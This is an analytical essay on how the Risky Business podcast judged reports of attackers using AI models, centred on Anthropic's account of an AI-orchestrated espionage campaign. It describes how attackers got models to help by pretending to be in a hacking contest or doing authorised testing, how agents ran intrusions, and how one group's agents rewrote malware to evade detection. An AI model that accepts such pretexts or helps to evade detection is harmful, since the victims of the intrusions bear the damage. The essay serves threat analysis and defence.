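# How the Risky Business podcast has judged reports of attackers using AI models

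## The show, its contributors and the kinds of report it discusses

Risky Business is an Australian podcast about computer security news. The journalist Patrick Gray started it in 2007 as a weekly discussion programme and still hosts it. It grew into a company, Risky Business Media, which now also publishes newsletters and several other podcasts. Risky Business' undated *Sponsorship* page offers advertisers more than 25,000 listeners a week, many of them executives who run security for their organisations.

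Since 2024, AI companies, Microsoft, Google and several security firms have published reports on threat actors who use large language models. Threat actors are people or groups, either criminal or working for a state, who carry out malicious activity on computer systems. Large language models are AI systems trained on text that can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. Gray and his colleagues discuss many of these reports soon after they appear and judge how credible and important they are.

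### Who speaks for what

Gray has written about security since 2001, first on the news desk of ZDNet Australia and from 2004 as a freelancer, according to Risky Business' staff page. He told Decibel, a venture capital firm he now advises, that he started the podcast partly to express opinions, which he felt print journalism did not let him do. Listeners therefore expect opinion as part of the format.

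His long-time co-host is Adam Boileau, a former exploit developer and penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their own systems. James Wilson joined the show after more than 20 years as an engineer and manager at companies including Apple and Amazon's cloud business. The staff page lists Boileau as technology editor, but newer episode pages give Wilson that title and list Boileau as "co-host at large".

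In the second half of 2026, a guest joined the show as its third speaker nearly every week. Brad Arkin, who has run security at Adobe, Cisco and Salesforce, joined Wilson and Gray in August for *OpenAI comes clean* and returned in October. Later guests included Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Jason Kikta, the security chief of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Guests have their own employers and backgrounds, and speak only for themselves.

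Tom Uren writes the weekly policy newsletter Seriously Risky Business and discusses each edition on a companion podcast. He spent 15 years at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and then worked at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. He also hosts Between Two Nerds with The Grugq, an independent security researcher who uses that pseudonym. In an early conversation about attackers and AI, *How threat actors are using AI to run wild*, Uren and The Grugq (2025) discussed how attackers use AI tools to fill gaps in their skills and resources. The Grugq has also been a guest on the main show, alongside Wilson and Gray, in *Agents are just ones and zeros, and tigers are just atoms*, so readers cannot identify the programme from his name alone.

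Catalin Cimpanu, who joined in 2022, writes the newsletter Risky Bulletin. The newsreader Claire Aird presents an audio version, according to the Risky Business *Podcasts* page.

### Crediting a view

Many people speak on Risky Business, so it is rarely safe to attribute a view to the show as a whole. Episode titles are unsigned editorial statements by the show. In November 2025, Boileau and Gray hosted *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*, an episode on the AI company Anthropic's account of a single espionage campaign. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group.) The title commits the show to the view that the report matters, but doesn't show what each host thought of the details. The episode's notes link to two articles, from Ars Technica and CyberScoop, that cast doubt on how much the AI had done without human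 help.

Other titles report someone else's judgement, such as Google's in "Google: Agentic hacking has 'crossed a threshold'", from late 2026. Titles can also seem to contradict each other when they are about different things. That autumn Risky Business ran an episode called "AI FUD intensifies" (FUD is short for fear, uncertainty and doubt) and, two numbered episodes later, one called "ARTEX damage approaches crisis levels". In the first title the show was mocking alarm about AI models misbehaving, while the second referred to damage done by people using a penetration-testing framework called ARTEX to attack others.

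That difference matters for the show's 2026 coverage, much of which concerned AI agents that broke into real systems while their developers were testing them. (An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands and carry out tasks with many steps.) According to its summary, the show found such accidents "pretty funny" in *Oops! Claude's accidental hacking spree*, an August episode by Wilson, Boileau and Gray. That remark is not a verdict on criminals or spies who use the same models on purpose.

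When Uren (2025) writes "we imagine" or "to us" in the newsletter edition *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, the text and the judgement are his, though the credit line names Gray as editor. By June 2026, Gray and the producer Amberleigh Jack were both credited as editors, as in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). An editor's approval of a piece is some evidence that they agree with it, but not proof. Cimpanu's is the only name at the head of the Risky Bulletin edition *Russian man investigated for extorting Conti ransomware group* (Cimpanu, 2026), although the staff page lists Boileau as that newsletter's editor.

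Spoken remarks need more care, because many written versions come from software. StationLM's *You can't patch the bugpocalypse* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode of 6 May 2026, has no speaker labels. The hosting software cPanel appears in it as "sea panel", and the length of one piece of attack code is given as 372 bytes in one place and 732 in another. The inconsistent length could be an error by the software or by a speaker. StationLM's list of quotations from the episode also credits Arkin with a remark that, judging by its place in the conversation, could as easily be Wilson's. Checking the recording would settle both points, and the show also puts most episodes on YouTube, where viewers can see who is talking.

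### Sponsors and a board seat

In each weekly episode, a host interviews someone from that week's sponsor. The show also runs longer sponsored interviews called Soap Box, and Snake Oilers, in which three vendors pitch their products. Some sponsors have a direct interest in how dangerous AI-equipped attackers appear. In the late-2026 episode with the Google title, for example, Edward Wu assessed ARTEX as the founder of that week's sponsor, Dropzone AI, so his was a sponsor's opinion, although it aired alongside the hosts' own.

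Some of the show's sponsors also supply guests or publish reports that it judges. The security firm SpecterOps has sponsored the show, and one of its staff, Robby Winchester, has been a guest co-host, according to Risky Business' episode list. The show's undated sponsorship page lists Google Security as a current client, and Google publishes some of the reports that the show judges. Gray told Decibel that he works with sponsors whose technical approach he respects, and that ten times more vendors want to advertise than he has room for. That demand makes it easier to risk annoying a sponsor, but it is hard for an outsider to test how far it has protected the commentary.

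Gray has a more specific interest in Knocknoc, which sells network access controls that connect a company's login system to its firewalls, so that a service need not be open to the whole internet. The notes to Gray's *Knocknoc glues your SSO to your firewalls for Just-in-Time network access*, an interview released on 26 March 2025, disclose that he sits on Knocknoc's board and helped it raise its first funding through Decibel. He mentioned the seat again on air in May 2026 while recommending controls of this kind, and named another company's product as an alternative. The seat gives him a stake in what defenders buy and a weaker one in the belief that attacks are getting faster, but no obvious reason to prefer one reading of a particular report about a particular hacking group.

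### How an intrusion proceeds

To say that hackers "used AI" is to say very little until one knows at which stage of the break-in they used it. The usual order is this:

| Stage | What the attacker does | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target's people and systems | Summarise public information about an organisation and its software |
| Finding a weakness | Looks for a flaw, a careless setting or a person to deceive | Read program code and point out likely mistakes |
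| Exploitation | Uses the weakness to get in | Help to write the code that takes advantage of a flaw |
| Credential theft | Collects passwords and digital keys | Pick out passwords from a large mass of files |
| Lateral movement | Goes from the first computer to others in the same network | Suggest which system a stolen account is likely to open |
| Data theft | Chooses what is valuable and copies it out | Translate documents and rank them by interest |

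Real intrusions are less orderly. Attackers often alternate between stealing credentials and moving through the network (lateral movement), and Uren's list of the stages puts lateral movement first.

Google has published cases from several stages of an attack. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI had made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, writing malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that the company believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has had no time to fix. Later in the year, Google's researchers described attackers whose AI agents took over a cloud system and then planned, built and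 ran a mass theft of credentials, all in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*.

The credential case is close to what the security industry calls an AI-orchestrated intrusion, in which an AI agent chooses and runs most of the technical steps and people make the main decisions. Such an intrusion usually requires an attack framework, which is software the attackers build to divide the intrusion into tasks, assign them to tools or agents, and collect the results.

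### Who can see what

Reports of this sort rest on three kinds of evidence, and each leaves a different part of the story in the dark.

AI companies can read what a customer typed and what the model produced, so they know a good deal about what an attacker wanted and how much the model helped. But they seldom see the victim. A customer may ask for a program to steal passwords and never use it, or use it on a network that the company cannot identify. The company must also notice the customer. Uren described a hacker who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies by presenting his requests as authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of the rules. When attackers run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, its developer has no usage records.

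A second kind of report is a detailed account of one campaign, such as the one Anthropic published in November 2025. It follows the operation from start to finish and can show who made which decision, which a tally of banned accounts cannot do. But it covers only one case, which the publisher chose. Outsiders can check it only if the publisher names victims or releases indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file signatures, that defenders can use to check whether they were attacked.

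In the remaining kind of report, security firms work from traces that attackers leave on victims' systems, on their own servers or in their malware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), for example, draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. Such investigators know that a break-in took place and what harm it did, but they seldom see the prompts, so they often have to infer the AI's part. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discussed one such case. The security firm Bitdefender had examined seven families of remote-access malware from a Chinese espionage group and concluded that AI had helped to build up the collection.

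Occasionally one organisation sees both sides. Google owns Mandiant and runs the Gemini models, and the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined evidence from both. Other evidence comes from careless attackers. The research group OALABS pieced together the case of the 14 companies from a copy of the hacker's working directory, which held his exchanges with the models and the records of his attacks. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers found an attacker's exposed server containing an AI reconnaissance system that had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Finds like these are the best evidence available, though they probably over-represent attackers who are bad at hiding.

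### Five meanings of "overstated"

A critic who calls one of these reports overstated may be answering any of five questions, and knowing the answer to one doesn't help much in answering the others.

One doubt is whether the reported events happened, including whether attackers got in and whether anyone was harmed. The answer is often only partial. In May 2026, Google had a real exploit that an attacker planned to use widely, but Google thought its discovery might have prevented the attack.

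Critics are right to point out that the techniques are often not new, but old techniques can still do new damage. In its summary of the Wu interview, the show says that the flaws ARTEX exploits are nothing new, but that its speed and reach let unskilled attackers try everything until something works.

Any figure for how much of an attack the AI carried out alone depends on what one counts. A person who approves the step from examining a network to breaking into it has typed only one word among thousands of automated commands, but has also made the most important decision. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers cautioned that what they had found was not yet fully autonomous hacking, and that one China-linked group had never got beyond trying to build its agent.

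Judging whether AI changed the speed or scale of an attack requires a comparison, which reports often lack. Six hours is impressive only if a competent team with ordinary scripts would have taken longer. Uren judged that the man who hacked 14 companies had questionable skills, which suggests that AI let him do work that used to require an expert, though nobody knows what he would have managed without it.

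One question is whether defenders must act differently. In early 2026 Uren and Jack discussed attackers' use of AI on their podcast, and the published summary said that AI was not game-changing so far but was altering the balance between attack and defence. Both can be true. If familiar attacks arrive faster and more often, an organisation has less time to repair each flaw and may need new habits, even though no single attack would surprise it. Gray's advice on hardening networks also addresses this question. A report can also be accurate in every detail and still give a defender nothing to do, because the precautions already in place would have stopped the attack.

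## Reports based on AI companies' own usage records

An AI company can start from hackers it already knows and look for their accounts, or start from suspicious activity and try to work out who is behind it. Microsoft and OpenAI took the first approach in February 2024. Microsoft, which then tracked more than 300 threat actors, gave OpenAI details of the infrastructure some of them used. OpenAI identified their accounts, examined what they had asked its models to do, closed the accounts and published a summary.

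Anthropic also starts from the activity, using automated checks to flag suspicious use for investigators to examine. The account holder is not always the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

AI companies' usage records seldom show what users did with the model's answers. Propaganda is easier to follow up than espionage because the result is public, whereas victims of espionage rarely publish anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) found that mainstream Latin American news outlets had published Spanish-language articles that a Chinese user had written with ChatGPT.

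### The first disclosures

Of the five state-linked groups in the 2024 disclosure, two were linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), they mostly used the company's models to look things up, translate, fix errors in code and do basic programming. The Russian group, known as Forest Blizzard or APT28, researched satellite communications and radar. Microsoft added that the Iranian group had a model write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving access), including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built.

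OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks. Both companies had an interest in these conclusions, but the examples they gave support them.

There is no known verdict from Gray or Boileau on this disclosure. In *Microsoft will replace Secure Boot certificates to avoid 2026 boot-pocalypse*, Cimpanu (2024) reproduced OpenAI's list of the groups and their requests without comment. Gray and Boileau's *LockBit gets absolutely rekt*, released a week after the disclosure, led with the police takedown of a ransomware gang, and the episode's summary and links do not mention the AI accounts.

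Google published its own study in January 2025, reporting that more than 20 China-backed groups had used its Gemini models for tasks such as reconnaissance, research into software flaws, scripting and translation. Google later described these findings as gains in productivity rather than new capabilities.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, focused more on what Google would stop seeing now that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model. He did not expect a capable domestic model to be a "gamechanger" for Chinese spies, but he thought it would make their work easier and leave Google's analysts with less to observe. Gray edited that edition. According to the summary of Uren and Gray's podcast about it, *DeepSeek a boon for Chinese APTs*, hacking groups would "certainly" pick up the models to try to speed up their campaigns.

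The prediction about visibility has held up well, although the best example involves a Russian group. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28 using malware against Ukraine that got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Google learned this from the malware, and Gemini's usage records would not have shown it. But the attackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, so another company could in principle have seen the requests.

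### From bug hunting to malware

Uren and The Grugq started from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report when they discussed attackers filling gaps in their skills and resources. The main show also covered AI models' hacking ability that month, but used different evidence. In *AI models can hack well now and it's weirding us out*, Jack, Boileau and Gray discussed AI systems that search for flaws so that someone can fix them. Google's system had found 20 flaws in open-source software, and one from the company XBOW was doing well on HackerOne, a platform where firms reward outsiders for reporting bugs.

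Two years earlier, Gray and Boileau had made an episode titled *Why LLMs aren't an exploit bonanza*. Judging by the titles, they later came to think much more highly of the models, but they don't assess a report about criminals or spies in either episode.

Google's November 2025 update on attackers combined Gemini account records with malware analysis. Google listed five malicious programs with what it called novel AI capabilities and declared "a new operational phase of AI abuse". It had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

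In *Why AI in malware is lame* (2025), according to its summary, Uren and The Grugq discuss how criminals and even state hackers "are being dumb about using AI". Google's own descriptions support this view. PromptFlux, one of the experimental programs, was meant to fetch new code from Gemini so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its developer had disabled the update function, however, and the program could not break into a computer or network.

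APT28's program was in real use, but it relied on Qwen to generate commands for listing a computer's details and copying office documents into a folder. A competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware in a few minutes. Because the malware depends on an outside model, defenders may also be able to cut off its access.

Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) has a harsher title, which is hard to reconcile with the three programs used in real operations. Assured (2025) quoted John Hultquist of Google, who accepted that most of the malware was experimental but called it "a step forward from hypothetical", which seems fair.

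The account records in the same update give a better picture of everyday use. After Gemini refused to help one China-linked group attack a system, the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got useful answers, and kept using the same excuse. Another group used Gemini to find its way around unfamiliar cloud systems, which fits the idea that attackers use AI to fill gaps in their skills. Iranian hackers asked for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt their campaign.

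Uren and The Grugq criticised how attackers used AI, but did not think AI was useless to them. In May 2026, in *The AI-first crime gang*, they discussed why adopting AI makes even more sense for criminal organisations than for ordinary businesses.

### Old techniques, faster

By March 2026 there were enough reports for *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) to review five publishers' work together. OpenAI's reporting included romance scams, one aimed at wealthy Indonesian men and another at American men in their forties who worked in medicine and liked to talk about golf online. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate their messages and make their invented personas sound authentic. They also used AI to produce images and websites.

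Uren complained of "more than a bit" of hype in many of the five publishers' reports. He thought attackers were using the same methods as before but working much faster, so defenders needed to apply the same basic protections more quickly. He particularly recommended phishing-resistant sign-in, which does not depend on a password or code that a fake website could capture.

OpenAI's scam cases support the first half of that judgement, since translation and a convincing persona only improve a familiar fraud. Uren relied on security firms for evidence about speed. CrowdStrike found that intruders took about half an hour on average to move from their first point of access to another part of the network, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. But the average had already fallen from almost 100 minutes in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Uren did not credit AI with the whole change.

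Anthropic has since published two larger bodies of evidence that are useful for testing what Uren wrote in March. There is no known comment from the show on either, although the hosts may have mentioned them on air without listing them in the notes.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About 67% of the users had worked on malware with Claude, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Most still wanted help with preparation, much as the state groups had in 2024.

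Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Addition avoids this, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it also means the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

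The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages do not describe everyone Anthropic banned, let alone attackers in general.

Their finding about skill is better supported. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A user's own ability was therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the account was, which again supports what Uren and The Grugq had said about gaps in skills.

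The September report weakens the objection that usage records don't show what happened to the victim. When an agent runs commands on a victim's computer, the results usually go back to the model, and the developer can see them too. Anthropic could therefore report that a Russian espionage group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The report also has some outside support, because Microsoft had described in July the method the group used to infect guests on hotel wifi.

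This group also achieved what PromptFlux's developer had wanted. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until they no longer did. The group kept the model out of the malware itself, so Uren and The Grugq's objection does not apply here.

Anthropic also linked several sets of accounts to ShinyHunters, a loose criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

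These cases show that some attackers succeeded while using Claude, which the early disclosures could not show. It is unclear how common such success is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It is also unclear how long the same people would have needed without AI.

Uren is still right that the techniques are old. Spies and criminals were stealing passwords and disguising malware long before language models existed. But his advice is incomplete, because the Russian group mainly got in through device code phishing, which gets victims to approve the attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page. Phishing-resistant sign-in does not reliably prevent this, so organisations also need to restrict device code logins.

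### Do open-weight models make restrictions pointless?

All of this evidence comes from customers whom a company can watch and ban. Companies' strongest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, were the subject of a dispute in June 2026 over how far to restrict them. Guru and colleagues rated an early version of Mythos close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren argued that month that hackers no longer needed to be customers of these companies, and he thought open-weight models had made the dispute moot.

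Uren's main evidence was an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. It performed competitively on structured security tasks against two leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released one or two months earlier. The man who hacked 14 companies had used those two models, and Uren thought the hacker could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. Users can also easily remove the safety limits on open-weight models.

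Uren thought limits on the companies' own models had a different weakness, which is that a criminal and an authorised tester may make exactly the same request and differ only in their intentions. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and concluded that governments should expect everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5.0 on their desk and focus on tightening security.

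Uren conceded that Kimi was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws, and that attackers could not simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself. About a week later the main show went further, at least in the title of Wilson, Boileau and Gray's *China closes AI vulndev gap as USA lifts Fable ban*. "Vulndev", or vulnerability development, is the work at which Uren had called Kimi weaker.

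The strongest reply to Uren is that restrictions are useful even if they only delay attackers' access. If the best models stay out of general use for some months, defenders can use them first to find and repair flaws. Guru and colleagues give a related reason for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic studies its most capable model before wide release. They write that Anthropic wants to design safeguards before attackers can use such abilities. The delay matters most for models' ability to find and exploit flaws, where Kimi still lagged.

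Anthropic's September report gives this reply some support. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, although attackers made heavy use of its weaker ones. A Russian espionage group and several criminals kept using Claude even though Anthropic could catch them there and open-weight models were free to download. Presumably they found Claude better or more convenient. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and attackers who had already switched to Qwen or Kimi would not appear in its records.

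Uren is probably right about routine hacking, for which models a generation old are good enough. But "moot" is too strong for the newest models, because even a few months' delay is useful if defenders take advantage of it. The main uncertainty is how long the delay lasts, and one evaluation of Kimi is not enough to settle that. As Uren pointed out in 2025, tighter limits also push attackers to open-weight models, where the AI companies can't observe them.

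## Anthropic's November 2025 report on a single espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Over the next ten days it worked out what the users were doing, banned their accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes the operation from the choice of targets to the theft of data. The company called the group behind it GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

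The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Most of the argument that followed was about that claim.

An operator entered a target into the group's attack framework, which gave Claude agents small jobs such as scanning for flaws or testing passwords. The framework then chose the next jobs based on what the agents found. The agents mainly used open-source tools that professional testers also use, and connected to them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. The attackers misled Claude about their purpose to get it to take part.

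People chose the targets, approved the move from examining a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to reach other systems in the network, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the systems behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by value, and the operator's part took five to twenty minutes.

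Claude was often wrong. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even so, it found signs that the group had obtained the intelligence it wanted and then passed its access to other teams.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for blaming China in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though office hours alone would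 fit a private contractor as well as a ministry. Klein said there was other evidence he could not share, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

### What "80–90%" measures

The report's best-known figure is that AI carried out 80–90% of the work. In the full report, this is a share of tactical operations, which are individual steps such as scans, password tests and database queries. Anthropic inferred the figure from the volume and speed of requests and from patterns of activity, but did not publish a count. Its shorter web summary uses the figure more loosely, as a share "of the campaign", and adds that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

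The two timed examples make the tactical figure plausible. The operator accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the combined time, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. But neither the number of steps nor the time they took measures how much each step mattered. According to Klein, for example, Claude did not go on to penetration testing until a person had reviewed the list of systems it had found.

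The figure also excludes the work of building the framework, which Klein called "human intensive" and the hardest part of the whole system. Someone had to write the software, set up servers and connect the tools before Claude could run an attack. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, which is more careful than Anthropic's web summary, where the company described an attack "without substantial human intervention".

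Anthropic's summary first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic also corrected this, to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is hundreds of times slower. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing prompts by hand, so it supports the claim that software was prompting the model, but it doesn't show how good the model's choices were.

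### The show's verdict

Boileau and Gray gave their verdict in the title of episode 815, "Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal", and put the story first in the episode's summary. The audio and video pages have no transcript, so the hosts' reasons are only in the recording. They evidently knew of the doubts when the episode came out, because their notes include two sceptical articles, one of them from Ars Technica with the disputed 90% figure in its headline.

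In his newsletter of 20 November 2025, which Gray edited, Uren wrote that he was surprised by the amount of scepticism among security researchers. He thought the framework was the innovation, and that it mattered little which hacking tools or AI model the group had plugged into it. The framework left people to make what he called management-level decisions, such as whether to accept a risk and which intelligence to collect first.

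Uren thought the campaign looked more like a research project on how to use AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation. This would explain why the group put so much work into the framework and so little into malware, unlike the Chinese group whose seven malware families Bitdefender later examined. A team testing whether an AI agent can run an intrusion has no reason to risk its best secret tools. But the targets were real, and if the group did hand its access to other teams, somebody also wanted the results, so the campaign may have been both a trial and a working operation.

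Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, offered a different explanation to CyberScoop. She said that Chinese state hackers who wanted secrecy would have built something in-house instead of using an American company's closely watched model. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. A later case makes this less convincing, because the Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September 2026 also used Claude but tried to hide what it was doing.

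Uren also repeated Klein's estimate that one person with the framework could do what would have taken a team of about ten. This was Klein's judgement, and Anthropic published no test of a human team against the same targets. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the framework, so a group may save little or no labour on a single campaign but could save a great deal by reusing the framework for years.

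Developments since then favour Uren's emphasis on the framework. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build, so newcomers can skip a good part of the hardest work. The episode title has also held up. The campaign deserved attention because other attackers could soon download its method, even though a handful of break-ins by a Chinese espionage group would not be remarkable in itself.

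### Who gains from hacking that makes mistakes

Uren's most useful argument is that attackers can tolerate an unreliable assistant if they have many possible victims. Ransomware crews, and states that steal commercial secrets, can move on to another victim if Claude bungles an intrusion. An agency that needs information from one well-defended person or office has no alternative target ("There's only one Vladimir Putin," Uren wrote), and a clumsy attempt may put that target on guard.

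An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an automated attack has a 10% chance of success against any one target, and the attacker makes 30 independent attempts. The expected number of break-ins is 30 × 0.1 = 3, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Now suppose a careful human team could attack only three targets in the same time, with a 40% chance of success against each.

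| Illustrative case | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one | Chance against one must-have target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 30 targets at 10% each | 3 | 96% | 10% |
| Careful team, 3 targets at 40% each | 1.2 | 78% | 40% |

Automation suits an attacker who will accept any victim, but one who needs a particular victim is better off using the careful team, because the other 29 attempts don't improve the odds against that target.

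The 10% figure is close to the campaign's reported success rate. SC Media took Anthropic's "handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets, or roughly 10–17%, and pointed out that a rate this low could reflect either good defences or a weak method. The distinction hardly matters for Uren's argument, since even a low success rate is worthwhile if attempts take little effort. But Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could confirm, so the true rate may have been higher.

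The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful. All of GTG-1002's attacks depended on the same framework and on accounts with the same company, so once Anthropic noticed the pattern, it could act against all of them together. In the example, a shared weakness like this would lower the 96%. Attacking widely also creates more activity for someone to notice, which is a drawback even for attackers who don't mind individual failures.

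Uren expected the main short-term users to be countries that hack broadly and accept high risk, naming China and North Korea. He thought Western agencies would find AI increasingly useful as an aide, but that the danger of errors would offset the gain in speed and scale. On the companion podcast with Jack, he included ransomware among the likely uses.

Much of what Anthropic reported in September 2026 fits this forecast. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields from education to energy, and the ShinyHunters criminals took whatever data they could access with stolen keys. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, a type of attacker Uren did not mention, used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

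The Russian espionage group in the same report is harder to reconcile with Uren's expectation that patient work like this would benefit least from automation. The group used AI at every stage. It focused mainly on Ukraine's government and armed forces and on the makers of military drones, and it also targeted particular people, including at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to its own devices, and it suppressed read receipts so that the owners would not notice while it copied their conversations.

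The case doesn't refute him, because the group had more than 20 organisations to choose from and could tolerate failing at some of them. Its operators also spent time correcting the automated workflows. But the case does suggest that his line between broad and focused hacking was too sharp. A careful service can automate phishing, setting up servers and sorting stolen mail, where mistakes do little harm, and have people handle the steps that might alert a target. Western agencies could do the same, but they don't publish accounts of their operations that would show whether they have.

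### The sceptics' objections

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so its report gave defenders nothing to act on. Murray (2025) made the same complaint in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed information-sharing agreements.

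That helps only the firms on the list. Uren did not address the complaint in his newsletter, and it still stands. Anthropic published indicators for several of the groups in its September 2026 report, so it can do this in at least some cases. The campaign's entry in ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques, does not provide independent confirmation either. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue, cites the same single source for every technique in the entry and describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

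Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Uren replied that he would expect a research project to use open-source tools, and that the new element was the software directing them. This is a convincing answer to the charge that nothing was new.

Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts supports the same conclusion. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar* reports that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics (the broader goals that techniques serve), about as many as a typical medium-risk attacker, yet received the maximum risk score of 100. A list of techniques clearly misses something about the campaign. The score is weaker evidence because it counts the model's contribution as a risk in itself, so an operation that relies heavily on Claude will tend to score high.

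Beaumont was still right about detection. If existing products detect the tools, an organisation that watches its alerts has a fair chance of catching an AI agent that uses them, though it may have only a few hours to do so.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted far more detail. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, she wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up and which ones standard tools could have done equally well. She also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were.

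Anthropic had answered part of this by listing the main points where people intervened and admitting that the model invented results. It did not publish a failure rate, any prompts or a comparison with ordinary automation. Uren described the division of labour clearly, but he repeated Anthropic's 80–90% figure without testing it. Easterly's question about standard tools is the most important one still unanswered.

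Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the story for another reason. He told Ars Technica, in remarks repeated in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Murray similarly thought that Anthropic's account implied unusually reliable work from Claude Code. But a handful of successes in 30 attempts, with frequent false reports, is not unusually reliable. An attacker also got this kind of help from leading models in the case of the 14 companies, which does not depend on an AI company's word.

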